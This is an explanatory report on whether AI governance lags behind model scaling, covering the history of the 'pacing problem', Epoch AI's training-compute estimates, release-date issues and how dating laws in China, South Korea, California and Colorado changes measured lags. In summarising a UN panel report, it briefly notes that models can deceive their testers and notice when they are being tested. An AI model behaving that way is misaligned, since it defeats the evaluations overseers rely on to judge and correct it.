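# Measuring whether national AI policy lags behind the scaling of AI models

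## The claim that AI governance runs years behind the technology

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, public plans and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Politicians, scientists and lawyers often say it runs several years behind the technology. On its face, anyone could check this claim, because companies release AI models and governments publish plans and pass laws on known dates. Yet the most prominent statements of the claim in 2026 include no figure for the time between such dates, and the people who make them do not all mean the same thing.

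### The technology and the policies

The debate is mostly about general-purpose AI models, the European Union's term for models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model by having computers process huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its outputs. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws set a compute threshold, above which extra rules apply. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

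Developers have made their largest models bigger and trained them on more data with more compute, which is called scaling. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, estimates that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the cost grows by a factor of about 43 in three years, which is not a long time to make a major law.

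Governments have responded with documents that differ in legal force. A national AI strategy sets out aims and plans and usually binds nobody. Soft law covers guidelines, codes of conduct, technical standards and voluntary commitments, which companies can ignore without legal penalty. A binding rule is a law or regulation whose breach can bring a penalty. A ministry can often publish a strategy on its own authority, but a statute must pass a legislature and may then give companies time before its duties apply. The same country can therefore look quick or slow, depending on which type of document an observer counts.

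### A length of time and a judgement

A governance lag is the time from a technical event, such as the release of a model, to the policy event that an observer has matched to it, such as the adoption of a law. The lag is negative when the policy came first. A governance gap is how far governance falls short of what the technology requires. Dates alone are not enough to measure a gap, because its size depends on a judgment about what the technology requires, and people disagree about that.

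A parliament might pass a law within months of a new product but give the regulator no staff to enforce it, so the lag is short but the gap is wide. A product can also go years without a law of its own while older law deals with the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies, but say it is uncertain whether liability rules suit harms that are hard to trace to a design choice.

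A rule adopted on time can still fall behind the technology. Several rules set their requirements by training compute, but developers have learned to improve a model's results by letting it use more compute when it answers. Bengio and colleagues observe that this may weaken compute thresholds. Two years after adopting a threshold, a legislature could find that it no longer identifies the models it was meant to cover.

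Writers on the subject do not always separate the two ideas. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which discusses AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, defines governance lag as both a delay and a "capability mismatch" between deployment and the institutional response. Much of this definition can be used for measurement. Liu divides the delay into the time until officials can reliably see what is happening, the time until institutions act on a verified signal, and the time until support reaches the workers or regions affected. Liu counts a changed legal obligation, a formal review, a funded support scheme or the delivery of material help as a response, but not a public statement or a preliminary consultation.

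On Liu's account, a sector that responds quickly to the deployments it can see may still show "substantial governance lag" because its reporting covers only a small share of all deployments. Responding faster would not reduce this kind of lag, which is a gap in coverage. A study that counts it as lag will report that governance is late when the problem is poor coverage.

### Where the claim comes from

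The idea is about a century old. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that in modern societies, inventions and other material things change first, and the customs and institutions that depend on them adjust later, after a period of strain. He called this "cultural lag". One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery had injured large numbers of American workers for decades before states began to pass workers' compensation laws around 1910. Ogburn's lag was thus a period of time whose beginning and end historians can try to date, though they may disagree.

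In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, gave a reason why late regulation is hard to avoid. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they cannot predict its effects well enough to know what to change. Once it is in wide use, its effects are plain, but so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave no typical delay, but his argument does add that acting early has drawbacks too, which complaints about slow governments tend to leave out. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI as the "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

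The modern version of the claim owes most to the legal scholar Gary Marchant. Larry Downes had already written in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In 2011 Marchant published a chapter on the "growing gap" between emerging technologies and the law, in a book whose subtitle gave the idea its usual name, the pacing problem. He argued that technologies are developing at an accelerating pace while the legal mechanisms that might oversee them are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others escape meaningful oversight altogether.

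Marchant used separate evidence for the speed of technology and the slowness of law. For technology, he cited Gordon Moore's 1965 paper on the growing number of components on a chip, counts of internet hosts, and the growth of GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences. For law, he relied largely on American scholarship about gridlocked legislatures and "ossified" rulemaking, the theory that procedural demands and court challenges have slowed agencies down. He also gave the example of opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it because they feared it could destroy the earth. A court spokesperson said that a decision on the merits might take several years.

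The trend in chip density and the research on slow agencies give reasonable grounds to expect law to be late, but they do not measure the time between a particular technology and the law that responded to it. The evidence that agencies are slow was also disputed at the time. Marchant cited Stephen Johnson's 2008 study of rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which is titled "Ossification's Demise?".

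Later writers have mostly kept Marchant's two-part structure. Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law’s Diminishing Capacity* describes innovation as speeding up while American agencies slow down, and attributes the slowdown to heavier legal and evidentiary burdens on regulators, party gridlock, and a habit of legislating only after a crisis. In Kaal's view, formal rulemaking takes so long that a rule about an innovative product is often obsolete before it is final. To shorten the delay before drafting begins, Kaal proposes that regulators use data on private investment to identify earlier which technologies need attention.

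### How people state the claim about AI in 2026

The clearest current version of this claim is in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems become markedly more capable "month-to-month", whereas a major law usually needs years to get from first draft through negotiation to implementation. Both halves are easy to support. In the year before the report, for example, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. But the comparison is between the time a model takes to get noticeably better and the time one law takes from start to finish. Calculating a lag also requires knowing when work on the law began relative to the technology it covers. A legislature that spends four years on a bill may have started two years before the relevant model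 came out.

In July 2026, forty scientists on a United Nations panel published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). One of its section headings states that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability "to measure or govern them". The six problems listed under that heading all concern measurement. Companies hold most of the information about their own models, models can memorise the answers to public tests, and many tests have become too easy. Models can also deceive their testers and may notice when they are being tested, and agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision are harder to test than chatbots. The section therefore gives solid support for the claim that measurement lags behind AI capabilities, but much less for the claim that governance does.

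The panel says little about lawmaking itself. It notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion, and adds that traditional policymaking has not been able to keep pace. For this last point it cites a 2025 study by the AI Alliance Network about what AI technologies will look like in ten years, which is an unlikely source of evidence about past laws. The claim is stronger in the press release, where the United Nations (2026) quoted the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that capabilities are outpacing scientific understanding and "governments' ability to adapt".

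Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN panel cites repeatedly, including for the dilemma over evidence. Because the two documents are not independent sources, their agreement shows that many experts find the claim credible but adds little evidence that it is true.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has raised the same theme in speeches. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) also reports his demand that the ability to govern AI evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself". The next day he told the Security Council that AI was reshaping economies, societies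 and security faster than current institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These appeals for action again compare two speeds, and the only length of time they give is the one-year deadline for future work.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which publishes yearly statistics about the field in its AI Index, makes a different claim, that the distance is increasing. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes HAI's summary of the 2026 edition, which describes a "widening gap" between what AI can do and how prepared people are to manage it. This is a gap in the strict sense because it concerns preparedness. The Index figures that Zweifel-Keegan cites are mixed. Reported AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but over the same period the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell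 from 24% to 11%, and the number of AI governance jobs grew by 17%.

Governments have also become more active. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the AI Index's chapter on public policy, reports as a headline finding that the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Counts like these could rise whether the lag was growing or shrinking, because they measure the amount of activity rather than the time between a technology and a policy.

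Specialists largely share the impression that governance lags behind AI. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed European experts using a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements. In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI development over the next ten years would be too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps, and 86% called this undesirable.

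The round had 22 respondents, so 81% means about 18 people, and only two of the 22 worked in industry. The respondents answered in mid-2024, well over a year before the paper came out and before any of the statements quoted above. The question asked for a forecast, and it combined a lag ("too fast to keep up") with a gap ("regulatory gaps"), so respondents who believed in only one of them could not say so.

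The written comments are more useful than the percentages. One expert noted that the EU AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and too early. Another, Respondent 7, accepted that regulation necessarily lags behind innovation but called this "an old argument and not universally true". Respondent 7 argued that the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, are technology-neutral, meaning they regulate uses and effects, whatever the technique behind them. On this view, a law states the values that new technologies must conform to, and it can do so before those technologies exist. Some legal scholars entirely reject the idea that law trails technology, on similar grounds.

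### Three claims under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. If T is the date of a technical event and P is the date of the policy event matched to it, the lag is L = P − T. The weakest claim is that policy comes after the technology (L > 0). A stronger claim is that L is several years. The strongest is that L grows from one technical event to the next.

Testing the first claim requires knowing which of two dates came first and having a reason to compare them. Choosing what to compare is the hard part, because people who agree on the dates can still disagree about which laws count as AI policy. For example, the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Someone who treats the GDPR as a rule for chatbots will conclude that policy came more than six years early. There are some grounds for treating it this way, since the experts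 in the survey by Ojanen and colleagues discussed whether ChatGPT complies with the GDPR. Someone who counts only laws written for AI will exclude the GDPR and may well conclude that policy came late.

The order of events is not enough to support the second claim. An observer has to define which events mark the start and end of the lag, then apply the same definition to a fair number of cases, since one slow law proves little about governance in general. The result can shift by years if the end point is a strategy or a first proposal instead of a legal duty on companies. Researchers have published a few such measurements, but the 2026 statements are not based on them.

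The third claim does not follow from the difference in speed between lawmaking and AI scaling, though people often infer it from that. Suppose that every law takes three years and that lawmakers begin work on the day a new technology appears. The lag L is then three years every time, however fast the models improve. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, they rise by a factor of 43 during each three-year wait. Faster scaling would increase that factor, and with it the technical progress made during the wait, but it would not change L.

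For the lag to grow, there must be some further mechanism, such as a queue. If a new technology appeared every year and a legislature could deal with only one at a time, at three years each, the first would wait three years for its law, the second five and the third seven. Another possible mechanism is the slowdown in lawmaking that Marchant described, if it is real and continuing. But laws seldom deal with models one by one. Once a compute threshold is in force, it applies to every new model above it from the time of release. A new lag begins only when something appears that the existing rule does not cover.

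Testing the third claim therefore requires a series of lags, all measured the same way, for technical events spread over a long enough period to show a trend. Testing whether the gap is widening in Stanford's sense instead requires scores for both capability and preparedness, each on a fixed scale, in at least two different years. Benchmarks provide rough scores for capability, but there is little basis for scoring preparedness. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured and that some have no means of measuring them.

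## Choosing and dating the technical side

To measure a lag, an observer first needs T, the date of the technical event. That event can be the release of a named model, the first model above a set level of training compute, a rise in a capability index, or the first documented harm. These events mark different things, and for the same law they can give starting dates years apart.

### Four places to start the clock

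A named release is the easiest event to date. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, for example. But the measured lag depends on which release is chosen. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper in May 2020. Starting from that paper adds two and a half years to the lag of any law passed after ChatGPT's release. An observer who picks the model after seeing the laws can therefore greatly influence the measured lag.

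A compute level leaves the observer less discretion, because it can be fixed before looking at any policy. It uses the same unit as laws with compute thresholds. It also yields a series of comparable events, such as the first models above 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which a test for a growing lag requires. However, most developers do not publish their training compute, so the date has to be estimated, and compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

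A capability index comes closer to measuring what legislators worry about. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. But there is no obvious score at which a law is due, so the observer has to choose one. Trends in capability also change as new models arrive. *METR Time Horizons* discusses one such trend, the length of the coding tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the research organisation METR. This length was originally estimated to double every seven months, but for newer models the doubling time is about three and a half months. The date at which the trend passes a given task length therefore depends on which estimate the observer uses.

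A lag study would need an exact date for a rise in capability, but even people with inside access may be unable to give one. The AI company Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whose reviewers had seen confidential data, calls it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed that threshold.

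Documented harm is the starting point closest to the reason for making a law, and Ogburn thought about factory accidents this way. But its date is when somebody recorded the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. The first recorded case may therefore come well after the first actual case. Counting from harm also leaves out the laws that work best, because if a law prevents the harm it was written for, there is no date to count from.

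The compute level is the natural choice for a claim about scaling because it is the only one of the four defined by scaling. A named release is a useful check on it, and the two overlap in practice because the date a compute level is first crossed is the release date of the model that crossed it.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Most dates of this kind trace back to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. It publishes what it calls the most comprehensive public databases on training compute, and both Stanford's AI Index and the UK government cite its work.

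The database of models held 3,545 entries on 13 June 2026. According to Epoch AI, it includes models that have reliable documentation, learn from data and have been trained. Staff mark a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, historical significance, or a training cost of at least $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can also add models at their discretion. Any model big enough to set a compute record will meet the cost criterion, so these rules affect counts of models more than the date of the first model above a given compute level.

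Some of the dates are approximate. Under Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, staff enter the 15th if they know only the month of publication and 1 July if they know only the year. This hardly matters for famous recent models, but the dates of older or obscure ones can be wrong by up to six months.

Where a developer publishes enough detail, working out the compute is simple. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text:

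C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta disclosed about 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1-405B, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has not disclosed these figures but something is known about the hardware, Epoch multiplies the computing speed of the chips by the length of the training run. It used this method to estimate 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

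For models with neither kind of detail, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve for each benchmark relating scores to compute. It then takes the median of the compute values implied by the new model's scores. To check this method, the researchers left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated the compute of each. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The method returned 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

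Epoch AI labels each record in the database by its uncertainty. A "Confident" figure should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" figure within 10 and a "Speculative" figure within 30. Because compute grows so fast, these factors translate into fairly modest errors in time. If frontier compute grows by a factor g each year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor f shifts the date at which the trend passes a given level by log f / log g years. With g = 5, Epoch's current figure, errors of a factor of 3, 10 and 30 shift the date by about 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 years.

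| Basis of the estimate | Error in compute | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, average error | 2.2× | about 6 months |
| "Confident" record | 3× | about 8 months |
| "Likely" record | 10× | about 17 months |
| "Speculative" record | 30× | about 25 months |

For a claim about lags of several years, an error of eight months is tolerable. An error of two years is not.

The first crossing of a threshold is dated by a model's release, so revising one compute estimate can move the date by months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the earliest model on Epoch's list above 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch labels its estimate "low-precision". If the true figure were less than half the estimate, GPT-4 would fall below the threshold and the first crossing would move to November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo and Inflection-2 were released. Every lag measured from the first crossing would then be eight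 months shorter.

### How many models, and how fast they grow

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. The newest models date from about May 2025, so the count is for mid-2025 and is far too low for the end of 2026. Only nine of the 33 have high-precision estimates. Eight have no estimate, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' computing resources. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. Some placements are judgement calls. Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch still lists the model at 10^25 because it outperforms Inflection-2, for which Inflection AI reported that amount.

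Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10^26, though the second estimate is speculative and the true figure could easily be below 10^26. Grok-3 was the first to pass that threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and came out in February 2025. That is 23 months after GPT-4 passed 10^25, so an observer who measures the lag from 10^26 instead of 10^25 starts counting that much later.

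The same work projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. These totals depend on what counts as a model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, but a regulator might count them as two.

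Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and rises tenfold in about 17 months. Compute has grown faster than the cost of training, partly because a dollar buys more computing each year.

The trend may not last. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and extending them further would not make economic sense. Developers could make up the difference with more chips.

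Data are scarcest for the latest models. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the long-run trend, the record should have grown about sixfold in those fourteen months. Somebody probably trained a larger model but published too little for an estimate, though it is possible that nobody did. Researchers who need the date of the first model above 10^27 FLOP for a lag study may have to wait years for it, or may never get it.

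Epoch revises its work. Its 2025 projection assumed growth of 4.6 times a year, and the figure is now 5. One of its pages still gives 1,000 citations as the threshold for a notable model, but the threshold in the current documentation is 5,000. Epoch defines "frontier" in one place as the ten models with the most compute at release and in another as the top five. Counts for recent years also tend to rise later, as staff find models they had missed. Epoch's changelog lists changes to definitions and layout but not to the estimates for individual models, so anyone who uses the data for dating should keep a dated copy.

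### Release dates are not clean dates

According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, then spent seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it. A frontier training run takes months, so GPT-4 must have passed 10^25 FLOP on some unpublished day before that August. Counting from the end of training instead of the release makes every lag measured from GPT-4 at least seven months longer.

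Companies also use models internally before selling them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. These self-reports are weak evidence for the size of the gain but good evidence that staff use the models. If a law is meant to govern what happens inside AI companies, the relevant date is when internal use begins, which outsiders rarely learn.

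Some models become known through their results before the public can use them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* In a similar case, Epoch added Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth to its list, with a preliminary estimate, while the model was still in training.

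Such cases need a stated rule. First public release is the easiest date to verify, and it is when voters and most legislators encounter the technology. But it comes an unknown and probably varying number of months after the capability exists, so lags counted from it are too short if the concern is what the technology could already do.

### When release differs by country

A model's release date can also differ from place to place, and the law may be the reason. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study, covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. For each release, the researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

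Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The researchers count 68 cases in all, so they evidently count a release twice if it was affected in both places. They tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. In nine they found another main cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that was not ready. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

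The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, above all the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more problems than text models. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers attribute the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply. They found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, but its provisions on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

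The delays were short for the best models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the ECI at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could use the model through its API from the same day as Americans. Delays became rarer over time, and the researchers found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026.

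By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had also restricted some models, including GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to frontier models more than European regulation does.

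The dates in this study are more reliable than the causes it gives for delays. Outsiders inferred those causes from public sources, and a company that is late to a market has some interest in blaming the regulator. The study has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review. Press coverage was less cautious. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) presents regulation as the primary cause in 56 cases and omits the study's qualifier "tentatively".

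Even so, the study shows that regulation can distort measurements of lag by moving the starting date. If a data protection rule delays a model's EU release by 71 days, and the EU later adopts a law on such models, the lag is 71 days shorter when counted from the European release than from the American one. A strict jurisdiction can thus look quick to regulate partly because companies release models there late. If a company never releases the model in Europe, there is no European starting date. The remedy is to use the first release anywhere in the world as T for every country, and to give the local date beside it where the two differ.

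### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Researchers measure training compute because models trained with more of it perform better, other things being equal. But other factors have changed too, and two changes in particular have weakened the link between compute and performance.

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Cotra describes a model's overall capability as a product, "effective compute", which can be written as

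E = A × C

where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. If A tripled every year, to take a round number for illustration, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would after three years match an older one trained with 27 times as much. Models with the abilities that the authors of a 10^25 threshold had in mind would by then pass underneath it.

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, made this case early and went further, arguing that compute thresholds have no basis in outcomes. In one test they cite, a model is given a picture and a phrase and must mark the object the phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. They also show that in under a year researchers raised accuracy on a standard image recognition test from 81.8% to 84.4% while cutting the operations required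 by 42%.

These examples do not fully support the conclusion drawn from them. The 42% saving is in the operations needed to process an image, not those used in training. A small specialist model beating a large generalist at one task is also little evidence about models that can do many kinds of task, the models that compute thresholds target. The argument about efficiency is stronger than the claim that compute is meaningless.

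The other change is that models now do more computing when they answer. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before replying, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The long-run trend in training compute does not explain a difference that large. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute there still helps.

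A compute threshold is therefore a good way to date growth in model size, but an increasingly poor way to date growth in capability. For thresholds crossed before late 2024, such as 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 crossed, size and capability were still growing closely enough together that the choice of measure makes little difference. For later thresholds, anyone interested in capability should also report a date based on a capability index.

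### A pace that changes

AI progress may have sped up since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If so, a measure based only on compute levels would not capture the acceleration.

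Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot determine which estimate is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

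The choice between released and unreleased models also affects whether progress appears to be accelerating. Epoch's index of the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no sign of a further speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this reading out. However, including the internal models raises the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is well within METR's margin of error. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but it is much less certain that the whole industry has sped up equally.

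When models improve faster, more progress happens during a lag of the same length. Over 18 months, the ECI would rise 9 points at the rate for non-reasoning models and 21 points at the rate since September 2024. Two laws with equal lags can therefore be out of date by different amounts when they arrive. A study can show this by reporting the rise in the index between T and P alongside each lag.

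## Choosing and dating the policy side

The lag depends on P, the date of the policy event, as well as on T. A single law can have half a dozen possible dates for P, spread over several years, and lawmakers can postpone or repeal the law after any of them. Most researchers take their dates from databases, which differ in what they include and which of these dates they record.

### The dates in the life of one law

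A policy usually begins with a government announcing that it intends to act, and the date of the announcement shows when officials noticed the technology. A proposal follows, such as a draft regulation or a bill, and its date shows when somebody had a definite text. The date of adoption, meaning the final vote or signature, shows when lawmakers committed themselves. The recognition lag is the time from the technical event to the first official acknowledgement, and the response lag is the time from that acknowledgement to the first binding rule.

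Two later dates, entry into force and application, are easy to confuse. A text becomes part of the law when it enters into force, but companies have to obey its duties only from the date of application. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official record of the state's 2024 AI Act, lists the Act as effective on 17 May 2024, the day the governor signed it, but its duties were to start on 1 February 2026. Treating the effective date as the start of protection would put that start more than 20 months too early.

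A law has little effect until a regulator has the staff, powers and detailed rules to enforce it. The date when effective enforcement begins probably matters most to the public, but governments seldom announce it. The first penalty is much easier to date and shows that the regulator is willing to use its powers, but it may come very late because companies are obeying the law.

If the complaint is that parliaments are slow, the lag should be measured to the date a law is adopted. If it is that people are unprotected, the end date should be when the law starts to apply or when enforcement is working. It is safest to record all of these dates and choose which one will serve as P before calculating any lags.

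### How the choice reorders the countries

The table below dates five laws from outside the EU in months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The release is only a common starting point for counting, and the laws are not necessarily responses to it. Colorado's two laws, for instance, mainly cover automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending.

| Law | Proposal | Adoption | Duties apply |
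|---|---|---|---|
| China, interim measures on generative AI | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | several bills | 25 | 38 |
| California, SB 53 | 25 | 34 | 37 |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | 16 | 18 | 38 as adopted; never applied |
| Colorado, 2026 Act | 41 | 41 | 49 (planned) |

China's internet regulator published its draft measures on 11 April 2023, issued the final text with six other agencies in July and put it into force on 15 August. The lag is under nine months whichever of these dates is used. The measures came quickly partly because agencies wrote them and could issue them without a vote in the legislature.

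South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act, so the Act has no single proposal date. It passed the Act on 26 December 2024 and gave companies until 22 January 2026 to comply. The government then promised not to impose fines for at least a year after that. The lag is about two years if it ends at adoption and more than four if it ends at the first possible fine.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The law requires developers of the largest models to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill's sponsor introduced it in January 2025 but added the main transparency requirements only in July, so even the proposal date is debatable.

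SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California adopted it seven months after the release of Grok-3, the first model above that threshold by Epoch AI's estimates. The legislature had passed an earlier bill with the same threshold, SB 1047, in August 2024, before any model was known to have crossed it. The lag would have been negative if that bill had become law, but Governor Newsom vetoed it exactly a year before he signed SB 53.

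Colorado adopted its AI law seven months before South Korea and 16 months before California, but its law is the last of the three to apply. The California and South Korean laws apply from dates three weeks apart.

### Postponement and repeal

Colorado's legislature passed the 2024 Act on 8 May, 28 days after its introduction on 10 April. The Act required companies to take reasonable care that "high-risk" AI systems did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it but wanted lawmakers to make it less burdensome, and they could not agree on how. In August 2025 they postponed the start of its duties to 30 June 2026 (Plural Policy, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*, the delay was meant to give legislators more time for substantive amendments.

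The Act was replaced before June. The AI company xAI sued to stop it, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general had agreed to the pause, and the court's order also covered any replacement passed in the same session (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It drops the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, and instead requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps decide something important about them, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review.

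The new duties start on 1 January 2027. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date and described the 2024 Act as "never implemented". Colorado adopted a broad AI law within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, but four years after the release none of that law's duties had applied.

The legislative record also understates how long the replacement took. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows 13 days between introduction and signature. But Polis had set up a working group on revisions shortly after the first Act passed, so most of the work came before the bill was introduced.

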